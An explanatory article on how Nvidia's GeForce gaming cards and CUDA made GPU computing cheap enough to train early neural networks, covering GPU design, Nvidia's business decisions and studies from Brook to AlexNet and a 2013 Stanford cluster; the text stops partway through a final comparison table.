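# Gaming graphics cards as the entry route into AI research, and their part in Nvidia's market position

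## Gaming cards, server accelerators and what training a model requires

A gaming card is a graphics card for playing video games on a personal computer. Its main part is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. From about 2010, researchers and students began to use gaming cards to train neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Most of those cards came from Nvidia, a Californian company that Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded in 1993 to bring 3-D graphics to ordinary PCs. Nvidia also sells server accelerators, which are processors for data centres, and AI companies train their largest models on accelerators of this kind.

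*Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) says that GPUs "democratized deep learning" (the training of neural networks with many layers) by opening it to anyone whose PC contained one. Dally and Keckler worked for Nvidia and Kirk had been its chief scientist, so they had an interest in making this claim. Simple arithmetic is enough to check the technical part, that a chip for games also suits neural networks.

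### What a GPU does

A 3-D game stores each object as a mesh of triangles. To draw the object, the computer works out where each corner falls on the screen, then which pixels each triangle covers, then the colour of each of those pixels. It places a corner by multiplying its coordinates by a 4-by-4 table of numbers, then doing a division that makes distant things smaller. Each corner can be calculated independently of the others, and so can each pixel. A 1,920-by-1,080 screen has just over two million pixels, so a game that redraws it sixty times a second needs more than 120 million pixel colours every second.

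A computer's main processor, the central processing unit (CPU), has a few powerful cores and suits work in which each step depends on the one before. A GPU instead has many small arithmetic units. The GeForce 8800, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2006, had 128 of them and could keep 12,288 small tasks, or threads, in progress at once. One thread might position one corner of a shape or colour one pixel. Even the earlier GeForce 6 had a peak of 108 billion calculations per second, against 8 billion for a CPU of the same period, according to Dally and colleagues.

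Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, the engineers who designed the GeForce 8800's chip, saw graphics as one case of a more general kind of computing. *NVIDIA Tesla* (2008) lists the traits of work that such a chip does well: thousands of calculations on independent pieces of data, a lot of arithmetic on fractional numbers, a steady stream of data from memory, and a user who cares more about the total finished in a given time than about the delay on any single item. They had scientific computing in mind, but neural networks fit the list just as closely.

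### Why a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a separate weight and adds up the products. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. People state a model's size as its number of parameters.

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit A has weights 2 and 1, and unit B has weights 5 and 3. The layer receives two examples of two numbers each.

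| Example | Input numbers | Unit A (weights 2, 1) | Unit B (weights 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4 | 2×1 + 1×4 = 6 | 5×1 + 3×4 = 17 |
| Second | 2, 3 | 2×2 + 1×3 = 7 | 5×2 + 3×3 = 19 |

The inputs form a 2-by-2 matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. The weights form another, and the four results form a third. Calculating the third from the first two is called matrix multiplication. Here it takes eight multiplications and four additions, and a chip with enough arithmetic units could calculate all four results at once, as it would the colours of four pixels. The network then applies a simple fixed rule to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the new table to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own weights.

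Real layers differ mainly in size. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the general rule that a layer with D inputs and F units needs about 2 × B × D × F calculations to process B examples. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has about 17 million parameters and needs about 34 million calculations per example. Large language models have many billions of parameters.

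The steps between the multiplications add almost nothing to the arithmetic. In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues counted the calculations in one layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of them. BERT is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

Training sets the parameters. The computer runs some examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times or more. The backward run adds two matrix multiplications per layer to the forward run's one, so a training step takes roughly three times the arithmetic of a forward run. It also takes more memory, because the computer has to keep each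 layer's results until the backward run reaches them.

Pretraining means training a model from scratch, usually on a very large collection of data. Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model on new data, usually far less of it. Inference means running the model to get answers, without changing its parameters. The demands on a card fall steeply from pretraining to inference, so a card that is far too weak to pretrain a given model may still run it easily.

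### Precision

A number's precision is how many bits a computer uses to store it. The common formats are labelled FP, for floating point, a way of storing fractions. FP64 takes eight bytes per number, FP32 four, FP16 two and FP8 one. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser but saves memory and, on a chip with the right circuits, speeds up calculation.

Many scientific simulations need FP64 because small rounding errors build up over a long run. Neural networks tolerate much more rounding. Dally and colleagues wrote that FP32 is more precise than deep learning requires and that FP16 is adequate for most of it. Nvidia has adapted its chips to lower precision. Its 2016 generation could do 10.6 trillion calculations per second in FP32 and 21.3 trillion in FP16. In 2017 the company introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. The first version handled 4-by-4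 blocks, doing 128 calculations at once. Nvidia added tensor cores to its gaming cards the following year.

People who only want to run a model can use even less memory through quantisation, which means storing the model's parameters in fewer bits, often four. *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025) gives the example of FLUX.dev, an image generator that needs over 23 gigabytes (GB) in the 16-bit format FP16 and less than 10 GB in the 4-bit format FP4.

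### Three limits on every card

How To Scale Your Model names three separate limits, any of which can be the one that matters, but buyers tend to compare cards by a single speed figure.

Advertisements quote a card's calculations per second. Nvidia's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, reaches 104.8 trillion in FP32 on its general-purpose cores, and more in lower precision on its tensor cores. A slower card can do the same job but takes longer.

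Video memory is the memory on the card itself, and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB of it. If the model's parameters and the task's working results do not fit there, the user must shrink the model, spread it over several cards or move parts of it in and out of the computer's slower main memory.

The speed of data movement is the least familiar of the three. A graphics card has to move numbers from video memory to its arithmetic units before it can calculate with them. The RTX 5090 can move up to 1,792 GB per second, but a modern chip calculates so quickly that it often has to wait for data.

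The H100, a server accelerator that Nvidia announced in 2022, can read 3,350 GB from memory per second and perform about a thousand trillion FP16 calculations in the same time. The parameters of the layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units fill about 34 million bytes in FP16, so reading them takes ten microseconds, while the arithmetic for one example takes about 0.03 microseconds. If the chip processed one example at a time, it would be idle almost all the time. Processing many examples together reduces the idle time because the chip reads the parameters once and reuses them for each example. By the textbook's calculation, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at a batch of 298. For a language model, an "example" here is one token, a word or piece of a word, so a single long document can supply the whole batch in training.

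Arithmetic is the bottleneck on an ordinary CPU. In *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026), layers built on matrix multiplication took 99% of an image-recognising transformer's inference time. But when Ivanov and colleagues trained BERT on V100s, Nvidia's server accelerators of 2017, matrix multiplications took only 61% of a layer's running time. The other 39% went to steps that do 0.2% of the arithmetic and are mostly spent waiting for memory. The researchers made training a layer 1.3 times as fast by rearranging how the data moved, without changing the model. The gap between calculation speed and memory speed has since widened. At FP16, the V100 could do about 140 calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte, and the H100 can do about 300.

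Training on several cards adds another limit on data movement, because data must cross between cards over a link called an interconnect. Splitting the work also makes each card's matrices smaller, and *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) points out that each chip then does less arithmetic for every byte it moves.

### GeForce and Tesla

Nvidia has sold gaming cards under the name GeForce since 1999. In 2007 it added a second line for scientific and industrial computing and called it Tesla. Microprocessor Report, a trade journal, set out the brands in 2008: GeForce for games, Tesla for high-performance computing, and a third name, Quadro, for professional graphics workstations. Nvidia dropped the Tesla brand in 2020, and its server accelerators now go by names such as A100, H100 and Blackwell. (Confusingly, Tesla was also Nvidia's name for the chip design inside the GeForce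 8800, which is the sense in Lindholm and colleagues' title.)

The first Tesla card, the C870, used the same chip as the GeForce 8800, which gamers had been buying for six months, but had no monitor output. Jon Peddie Research's *The Evolution to AI GPUs* traces today's data-centre products to Nvidia's practice of adapting consumer chip designs for reliability and sustained work. Nvidia has continued to use some chips in both gaming cards and data-centre products.

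| Chip | Gaming card | Professional or server product |
|---|---|---|
| G80 | GeForce 8800 (2006) | Tesla C870 (2007) |
| GK110 | GeForce GTX 780 (2013) | Tesla K20 (2012) |
| GA102 | GeForce RTX 3090 (2020) | A40 (2020) |
| AD102 | GeForce RTX 4090 (2022) | L40 (2022) |
| GB202 | GeForce RTX 5090 (2025) | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (2025) |

The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 both use the GB202 chip, but Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, a technical review, notes that the RTX 5090 has 170 of the chip's 192 processing blocks switched on and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188. The cards differ much more in memory and price.

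The table also leaves out the accelerators that AI companies use for their largest training runs. Since 2016, the P100, V100, A100, H100 and their successors have used chips that no GeForce card contains, with faster memory and faster links to other chips. The gaming and data-centre chips are still related. At the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia (2025) presented its current gaming cards as the "same architecture" as its data-centre Blackwell chips, optimised for a different use. For a programmer, this relationship matters more than the chip numbers because the same tools work on both.

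Those tools are built on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system for writing general-purpose programs for its GPUs in a slightly extended version of C. The same program can run unchanged on a small gaming chip or a large server chip because the GPU itself divides the work among however many cores it has.

Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006 and released it in 2007. In the 2008 ACM Queue article *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, John Nickolls of Nvidia and his co-authors wrote that CUDA already had tens of thousands of developers, partly because the hardware was cheap and easy to find. Much of that hardware was in PCs that people had bought to play games on, and a research community came to learn on it.

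## Why Nvidia made every gaming card programmable

Researchers were using gaming cards for general calculation several years before CUDA, because the cards were fast and cheap. *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*, Buck and Purcell's chapter in a handbook for graphics programmers, put the speed of the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra, a 2003 gaming card, at over 20 billion multiplications per second. A Pentium 4, a common PC processor of the time, could do about 6 billion in theory, and its memory was only a quarter as fast. But programmers could use a GPU's arithmetic units only by giving it something to draw, so they had to disguise any other calculation as a drawing.

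### Calculating by drawing

Ian Buck and Tim Purcell, who were both at Stanford University, explained the trick with a simulation of moving particles. It went like this:

1. The programmer stored the particles' positions and velocities in a texture, an image that a game would normally wrap around an object. Each pixel held the numbers for one particle where a game would keep the amounts of red, green and blue.
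2. The programmer wrote the physics as a fragment program, the kind of small program that a GPU runs to choose the colour of a pixel.
3. The computer told the card to draw a rectangle with exactly as many pixels as there were particles.
4. The GPU ran the fragment program once for every pixel. Each run looked up one particle in the texture, worked out its new position and put that out as a "colour".
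5. The finished picture never went to the screen. It was the table of new positions, and the programmer could use it as the texture for the next step.

This worked well for particles that did not interact. Many other tasks were awkward, because a fragment program could write only to its own pixel. To find the largest number in a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the programmer had to draw ten pictures, each a quarter the size of the one before, until a single pixel held the answer. Sorting the same million numbers required drawing 210 pictures. Getting results back to the main processor was also slow, because data could leave the card at only an eighth of the speed it could arrive.

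Buck wanted programmers to be able to use GPUs without disguising their calculations as graphics. He had come to GPUs through games, and at Stanford he had joined 32 GeForce cards together to run titles such as Quake at very high resolution. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) presented a programming language that added a few features, mainly streams and kernels, to C, which most scientific programmers already knew. A stream is a collection of data items that the computer may process in any order, and a kernel is a function that the GPU applies to every item in a stream.

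To simulate particles in Brook, a programmer would declare a stream of particles, write a kernel that moves one particle, and call the kernel on the stream. Brook's compiler translated the kernel into a fragment program. While the program ran, Brook's runtime software put the streams into textures, had the card draw a rectangle and collected the result, so the programmer no longer had to think about drawing.

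Buck and his colleagues tried Brook on five tasks, including ray tracing and dividing an image into regions. Their programs ran up to seven times as fast as CPU versions and about as fast as GPU code that experts had written by hand. One of the tasks was multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, the calculation a neural-network layer performs for a single example.

Brook hid the graphics hardware from programmers, but its kernels still ran as fragment programs, with the same limits on where they could write. Nvidia, which could change the hardware, hired Buck in 2004 and paired him with John Nickolls, its director of architecture for GPU computing. The two began turning Brook into CUDA.

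### The GeForce 8800 and CUDA

Earlier GPUs had one set of processors for placing the corners of triangles and another for colouring pixels. A scene with a few large triangles left the first set mostly idle, and a scene with many tiny ones could leave the second set short of work. In the GeForce 8800, Nvidia replaced both with 128 identical processors that could do either job. This helped games and also let general-purpose programs use the whole chip. Earlier processors had worked on groups of four numbers, which suited colours and coordinates. The new ones handled one number at a time, so they could run ordinary C code without wasting capacity.

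These changes made sense for graphics alone, but others did not. Nvidia's slide deck *G8x Hardware Architecture* (2006) lists two features added for general computation. Shared memory let threads pass intermediate results to each other on the chip. Scattered writes let a thread write anywhere in video memory, whereas a fragment program could write only to its own pixel.

With CUDA, the particle programmer keeps the particles in an ordinary list, writes a C function that moves one particle, and states how many threads to start. Each thread uses its number to pick a particle. The program uses no textures or rectangles, and a thread can also look up nearby particles to work out collisions. Buck later told Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* (2026) that he had aimed to change C "as little as possible", and that inventing a new language would have been "the academic thing".

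Nvidia (2006) announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, the day it launched the GeForce 8800, and said the new card could already run it. Only registered developers could get the programming tools until Nvidia (2007) released a public test version on 16 February 2007.

Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) reported the launch of two cards, priced at $599 and $449. Each chip had 681 million transistors, twice as many as before. Nvidia expected the first buyers to be "hardcore gamers". A PC with one of these cards could also run other calculations, although the article said this required a workstation "or other advanced setup".

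### Why the cheap cards got it too

Nvidia could have kept CUDA for the Tesla line, where customers would pay more for it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* why it did not. (Huang left the post for a time in 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.)

Huang argued that programmers choose a system mainly for the number of people who can run what they write. His example was x86, the much-criticised design of Intel's PC processors, which outlived more elegant rivals because so many people already owned x86 PCs. A new system has no users to attract programmers, and without programs it gains no users. Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce cards a year to gamers. If every card could run CUDA, the number of people able to run CUDA programs would grow whether or not the buyers cared. Cloud computing was not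 yet an option, he added, so a student's or scientist's own PC was the obvious place to put a parallel computer.

Nvidia applied this plan to its cheaper cards too. Its *Form 10-K* (2009), the annual report for the year to January 2009, described CUDA support "across a wide range of price segments", with the modest GeForce 9500 GT as one example. Apple's MacBook laptops came with a small GeForce chip as standard that year, which could also run CUDA.

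Nvidia also had more immediate reasons, which Huang's account leaves out. The GeForce 8800 and the first Tesla card used the same chip, so to keep programmability out of gaming cards, Nvidia would have had to switch it off or design a second chip. Games could also use it for physics, which was among the applications in the 2006 announcement. In 2008 Nvidia bought Ageia, whose PhysX software simulated things like debris and cloth in games, and made PhysX run on GeForce cards. Nvidia could therefore sell some of this computing ability to gamers, although Huang recalls a burden that "none of the gamers would appreciate".

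### What it cost

Nvidia divided its accounts into four product lines at the time, and CUDA was not one of them, so the public estimates of its cost are recollections of people at the company. Huang told the podcast that CUDA raised costs by 50% at a company with a 35% gross margin, and that this consumed all of its gross profit. On a $100 sale, a 35% gross margin means the products cost $65 to make. A 50% increase brings that to $97.50, which leaves $2.50 for engineers, marketing and everything else. Huang also remembered Nvidia's market value falling from between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion. Buck said CUDA "cost the company billions" and made no money for ten years.

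The published figures are less dramatic. Nvidia lost $30.0 million in fiscal 2009 and $68.0 million in fiscal 2010, according to a results release on the hardware site TechPowerUp. The second loss was about 2% of that year's revenue. With a gross margin anywhere near 2.5%, Nvidia would have lost far more. In the last quarter of fiscal 2010, its adjusted margin was 44.7%. Huang's 50% may therefore be an early estimate or apply to a single chip, but it cannot apply to the whole company's costs in those years.

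Other factors besides CUDA contributed to the losses. Fiscal 2009 included the worst months of the financial crisis, and Nvidia's share of the market for separate laptop graphics chips dropped from 75% to 63%. Nvidia reported in its *Form 10-K* (2010) that its manufacturers could not make enough of its newest chips, so it had to ration them among customers. When Nvidia announced the fiscal 2009 results, Huang called the year "extremely difficult" and listed CUDA among its achievements.

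The market value is harder to check because the annual reports give it for only one day a year. Outside shareholders' stock was worth $6.1 billion in July 2008 and $6.7 billion in July 2009. With 542 million shares outstanding, a total of $1.5 billion would mean a price below $3 a share. If the value fell that far between those dates, it recovered within months. That does not fit Huang's memory that it stayed down "for a while" and climbed back slowly.

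The decision was still expensive. Nvidia was adding circuits and software that most customers had not asked for, and it kept doing so through two years of losses. But the story that Nvidia nearly ruined itself for CUDA comes from executives looking back after CUDA had succeeded.

### Gamers and the fixed cost

Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells ten thousand or ten million of them, so each buyer's share of that cost falls as sales rise. To illustrate with invented figures, not Nvidia's, suppose a chip costs $400 million to design and each card then costs $200 to make.

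| Illustrative cost per card | 10,000 cards sold | 10 million cards sold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the design cost | $40,000 | $40 |
| Manufacturing | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $40,200 | $240 |

If a company designed this chip only for scientists and had 10,000 buyers, it would have to charge more than $40,000 a card to break even. A scientist can buy the same chip for a few hundred dollars if ten million gamers want it too. Nvidia made the same point in the 2010 report, crediting "mass market economies-of-scale" for a range that ran from professional workstations to consumer PCs.

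If CUDA added $50 million in design and software costs and $10 of silicon to each card, the extra cost over ten million cards would be $150 million, or $15 a card. Huang believed gamers would pay only a certain price for a card, whatever it cost to make. If he was right, gamers paid for the chip and Nvidia's shareholders paid to make it programmable, at least until customers with larger budgets arrived. Either way, researchers got a programmable chip for the price of a gaming card.

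Gamers also paid for frequent improvements. Buck and Purcell noted that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose from 8 billion to 20 billion calculations per second in six months of 2003, while the Pentium 4 took two years to go from 4 billion to 6.3 billion. Scientists alone could not have funded new chips at that rate.

### Who had the cards

Sales figures show how many cards Nvidia shipped, but not how many were in machines whose owners might use them for calculation. One early measurement comes from SETI@home, a project in which volunteers let their computers search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. BOINC, the software that handed out the work, began recording GPUs in September 2009. *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (Heien, Kondo and Anderson, 2010) gives the results for that month and for a year later. GeForce's main rival in the survey was Radeon, the gaming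 brand of ATI, which the chipmaker AMD had bought in 2006. The last two rows below are products of the survey's percentages.

| SETI@home volunteers' computers | September 2009 | September 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a GPU | 12.7% | 23.8% |
| GeForce, among those with a GPU | 82.5% | 63.6% |
| Radeon, among those with a GPU | 12.2% | 31.5% |
| GeForce, among all computers | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Radeon, among all computers | 1.5% | 7.5% |

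GeForce lost share among the computers with GPUs but was still in twice as many machines as Radeon in 2010, and its share of all volunteers' computers had grown by almost half. The project had between 300,000 and 350,000 active computers in the preceding years, so if that number held, roughly 50,000 of them contained a GeForce card. The survey doesn't measure either brand's share of all PCs, because volunteers are not typical PC owners and the count depends on which cards BOINC could recognise. It does show that many people already owned a suitable Nvidia card. Many also owned AMD cards by 2010, so the number of cards in people's PCs cannot fully explain Nvidia's later lead.

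The cards averaged 659 megabytes of video memory in 2010, and fewer than 2% had more than 1 GB. Heien and colleagues thought that programs needing a lot of memory might not suit volunteers' cards for some time.

### Physicists on gaming cards

By early 2009 Nvidia counted more than 25,000 CUDA developers, working on problems such as medical imaging, financial risk and the movement of molecules. During the following year Nvidia announced that AMBER, a program that drug researchers use to simulate molecules, ran up to 50 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU, though this was the company's own best-case figure.

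Some of the earliest scientific users of GPUs were physicists working on lattice QCD. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the force that holds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. Physicists calculate its predictions on a lattice, a grid of points in space and time. Each point depends mainly on its neighbours, so a GPU can work on many points at once. Egri, Fodor and colleagues published the paper *Lattice QCD as a Video Game* in 2007.

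Waseem Kamleh's group at the University of Adelaide bought GeForce gaming cards because it could not match the machines of its foreign competitors. In *GPUs*, presented at a conference in June 2012, Kamleh (2012) compared academic supercomputing in six countries by dividing each country's total speed by its number of highly ranked universities. Australia had 48 trillion calculations per second for each university, the United States 300 trillion and Japan 814 trillion.

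| Nvidia card | Calculations per second, FP32 | Calculations per second, FP64 | Error-correcting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 580 | 1,581 billion | 166 billion | No |
| Tesla M2090 | 1,331 billion | 665 billion | Yes |

The Tesla and the top gaming card both had 512 cores of the same design. The Tesla cost roughly four times as much, and the gaming card gave nearly five times the FP32 speed per dollar. The Tesla was far faster at FP64, and its memory could correct occasional bit errors.

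One stage of Kamleh's work needed those advantages. Generating the background fields, the starting point for everything else, usually requires FP64, and an error there is hard to notice afterwards. A Japanese collaboration had already generated fields and shared them with other researchers. FP32 and ordinary memory were enough for the next stage, which calculates how quarks move through the fields, because it tolerates errors of about one part in 100,000 and the researcher can check an answer by putting it back into the original equation.

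The cheap cards still caused trouble on large grids, where the usual method for solving the equations often failed to settle on an answer in FP32. Kamleh replaced it with an older, steadier method, modified to check its own result and restart when necessary. Many early users similarly had to adapt their mathematics to hardware designed for games.

### Was deep learning a lucky accident?

The record supports much of the sceptical view that Nvidia did not foresee deep learning and was simply in the right place when it arrived. When Nvidia announced CUDA, it named product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics as uses, and it added oil exploration, bioscience and finance at the 2007 release. Neither list included neural networks. Nvidia wrote in its *2011 Annual Review* (2011) that it had begun building high-end parallel processors half a decade earlier because it expected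 electricity to limit the size of data centres. Huang later gave a different explanation, about the installed base, but even in that account he expected only that "eventually something amazing will happen".

But Nvidia moved into general computing deliberately. On the day of the launch Michael Hara, its head of investor relations, told the Associated Press that the chip was "opening up beyond gaming markets". Dean McCarron, an analyst at Mercury Research, predicted in the same report that graphics chips would become more general-purpose and that there would be no going back. Nvidia had hired Brook's author two years before, put circuits into the GeForce 8800 that games did not need, and kept CUDA on its gaming cards even though most of the revenue came from people who had no use for it. It was betting that somebody would find a valuable parallel program, and selling the cards widely made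 it more likely that this person would own one. That is roughly what happened with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012.

Nvidia's larger piece of luck was that neural networks worked well in FP32, where its cheap gaming cards were as good as its expensive Tesla cards. Nvidia was selling Tesla cards to scientists partly on their FP64 speed, and it was cutting back FP64 on gaming cards. The GeForce GTX 680 of 2012 had about twice the FP32 speed of the GTX 580 but only 57% of its FP64 speed. If the major new use for GPUs had been a simulation that needed FP64, a student with a gaming card would have had a poor chance of discovering it.

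## The first neural networks trained on gaming cards

When researchers first ran neural networks on gaming cards, they had to express every calculation as a graphics operation, and the early gains were modest. Over the next nine years the networks grew, the cards became faster and CUDA made them easier to program. By 2013 a Stanford group could use three computers full of gaming cards to repeat an experiment for which Google had used a thousand machines.

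### Before CUDA

Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung of Soongsil University in Seoul used a neural network to find text in images and video. The network examined one 11-by-11-pixel square at a time across the whole image, which was slow on a CPU. In *GPU implementation of neural networks* (2004), Oh and Jung combined many squares into one matrix and multiplied it by the network's weights on a Radeon 9700 Pro, a gaming card made by Nvidia's rival ATI. The card took about a twentieth of the CPU's time. Only 6% of the card's time went to the multiplication, and most of the rest went to packing the data into textures. Oh and Jung did not name the CPU, so the speedup is hard to interpret. They used the card only for inference.

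A group at Microsoft Research was trying to speed up training because a handwriting recogniser could take three weeks or more to train. Microsoft first filed for a patent on the idea, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, in December 2003, four weeks before Oh and Jung submitted their paper. One of the three inventors was Ian Buck, the Stanford student behind Brook.

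Steinkraus, Buck and Simard described their experiment in a 2005 conference paper, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*. Dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster", they wrote, because it was expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. A good gaming card cost $200 to $500, and code written for one generation of cards ran faster on the next. They rejected several other methods, including decision trees and support vector machines (which sort examples into categories by finding the widest gap between them), because these methods fetched too much data from memory.

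Their network had two layers and learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Training required about twenty different fragment programs. The table gives speeds for a network with 1,000 units in its first layer, relative to the group's own code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

| Hardware | Training speed | Inference speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 with Intel's mathematics library | 2.2 | 1.1 |
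| GeForce 6800 Ultra (Nvidia) | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Radeon X800 (ATI) | 7.0, but with twice the errors | 3.4 |

The GeForce trained networks only one and a half times as fast as a CPU running Intel's library, and with 200 units it was slower than the CPU. Few people would have learned graphics programming for such a small gain. The Radeon was much faster, but it stored numbers in 24 bits, and the network it trained made about twice as many mistakes as one trained on the CPU. The GeForce used 32 bits and matched the CPU's accuracy.

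Buck was already at Nvidia building CUDA when the paper came out, so someone on the CUDA team knew that a GeForce could train a neural network.

A 2006 network for reading documents ran four times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU, according to The Chip Letter (2025), a newsletter on computing history. Jung, who had used the ATI card in 2004, co-wrote *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008), which used Nvidia's CUDA instead of a graphics language because such languages required programmers to know computer graphics.

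### A hundred million parameters on one card

Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford worked on deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The examples they found in recent papers had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted to train networks with 100 million. For *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), they used a GeForce GTX 280 with 240 cores and 1 GB of video memory. The 100 million parameters fitted in that memory because they take up 400 megabytes in FP32.

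The main difficulty was moving data to and from the card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the card took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that was calculation. The rest was copying the matrices from the PC's main memory and the answer back. The Stanford group therefore kept the parameters on the card throughout training and sent the training images in large batches.

| Inputs × units in the layer | Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speed-up |
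|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 |

The times are for one million training examples. The comparison is fairer than many from the period, because the CPU used both its cores and the faster of two well-optimised mathematics libraries. The card's advantage was greatest on the largest matrices, which gave all its threads enough work. For a four-layer network with about 100 million parameters, the group cut training time from several weeks to about a day. They measured only speed and did not show that the larger network was better at recognising anything.

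### Handwritten digits

A group in Lugano, Switzerland, provided evidence on accuracy the following year. Many researchers then believed that ordinary backpropagation, which works backward through a network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, did not work well in networks with many layers because the error signal fades as it passes back through them. The best results on MNIST came from more complicated methods. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether plain networks just needed more training.

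"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) describes five networks trained on one GTX 280, the same model of card a Stanford group had used. Every image was slightly rotated, stretched and distorted before each pass through the data, so the networks almost never trained on the same picture twice. In four networks of increasing size, from 1.3 million to 12.1 million parameters, the error rate fell from 0.49% to 0.46%, 0.41% and 0.35%. The largest took 114.5 hours to train. The card was about 40 times as fast as a CPU, on which the same run would have taken around six months.

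The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, against 39 for the previous record. A difference of four digits could easily be chance. The steady improvement as the networks grew is more persuasive, as is the fact that a decades-old training method matched much more elaborate ones. Cireşan and his colleagues concluded that faster hardware might matter more than better algorithms. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), combined several networks and beat every published method on the same test.

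### AlexNet

Recognising digits is an easy problem, with ten categories and tiny grey images. The ImageNet competition was much harder. It gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and scored them mainly on top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which none of a program's five best guesses was right. Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, entered in 2012 with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, his supervisor. Their network became known as AlexNet.

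AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million parameters. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning that the network slides small filters of weights across the picture. A filter in the first layer covered 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it had 363 weights, which it reused at 3,025 positions. A convolutional layer therefore does a lot of arithmetic for each number it reads from memory, which suits a GPU. The last three layers connected every unit to every unit in the layer before. They held nearly all the parameters but did less than a tenth of the arithmetic.

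Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two GeForce GTX 580 cards because it did not fit on one. Each card had 3 GB of video memory and cost $500 at launch. The network's parameters took up only about 240 MB in FP32, but the cards also had to hold the correction to each parameter and every layer's results for a whole batch of images.

He put half of each layer's units on each card. The cards could read each other's memory directly, but exchanging results at every layer would have taken too long, so he let the two halves share results only when entering the third layer and the last three layers. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, each filter used only what its own card had calculated. The three researchers also trained a smaller network that fitted on one card, with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers. Its top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points higher, and it took slightly longer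 to train.

The network went through the 1.2 million photographs 90 times in five to six days of training. Figures in The Chip Letter can be used to estimate how efficiently the cards ran. One forward run takes 1.43 billion calculations and a training step about three times that, so the whole training took roughly 460,000 trillion. At their combined peak of 3.16 trillion calculations per second, the two GTX 580s would have finished in 41 hours. Krizhevsky therefore got about 30% of their theoretical speed, which was respectable for code he had to write himself. The version the Computer History Museum has since published has about 6,000 lines of CUDA.

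The AlexNet team won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. A single network, trained on two gaming cards in under a week, had an error of 18.2%, though people often credit it with the 15.3%. The single network would still have won by eight points. The other leading teams used features designed by hand.

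AlexNet convinced people whom earlier results on digit recognition had not persuaded. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton formed a company, DNNresearch, which Google bought. They predicted in their paper that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results, and any laboratory with a few hundred dollars for a gaming card could test that.

### Three computers against a thousand

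Google had been training large networks without GPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections, spread over 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. After three days of training on 10 million unlabelled images, some of its units responded to faces or to cats. Andrew Ng, who had worked on the Stanford belief networks, was one of the researchers.

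The next year Ng and others at Stanford, with Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, repeated the experiment on gaming cards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval et al., 2013) describes their cluster of 16 servers, each with four GeForce GTX 680s. ("COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing.) Three of the servers were enough to train a network with a billion parameters.

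| | Google, 2012 | Stanford and Nvidia, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
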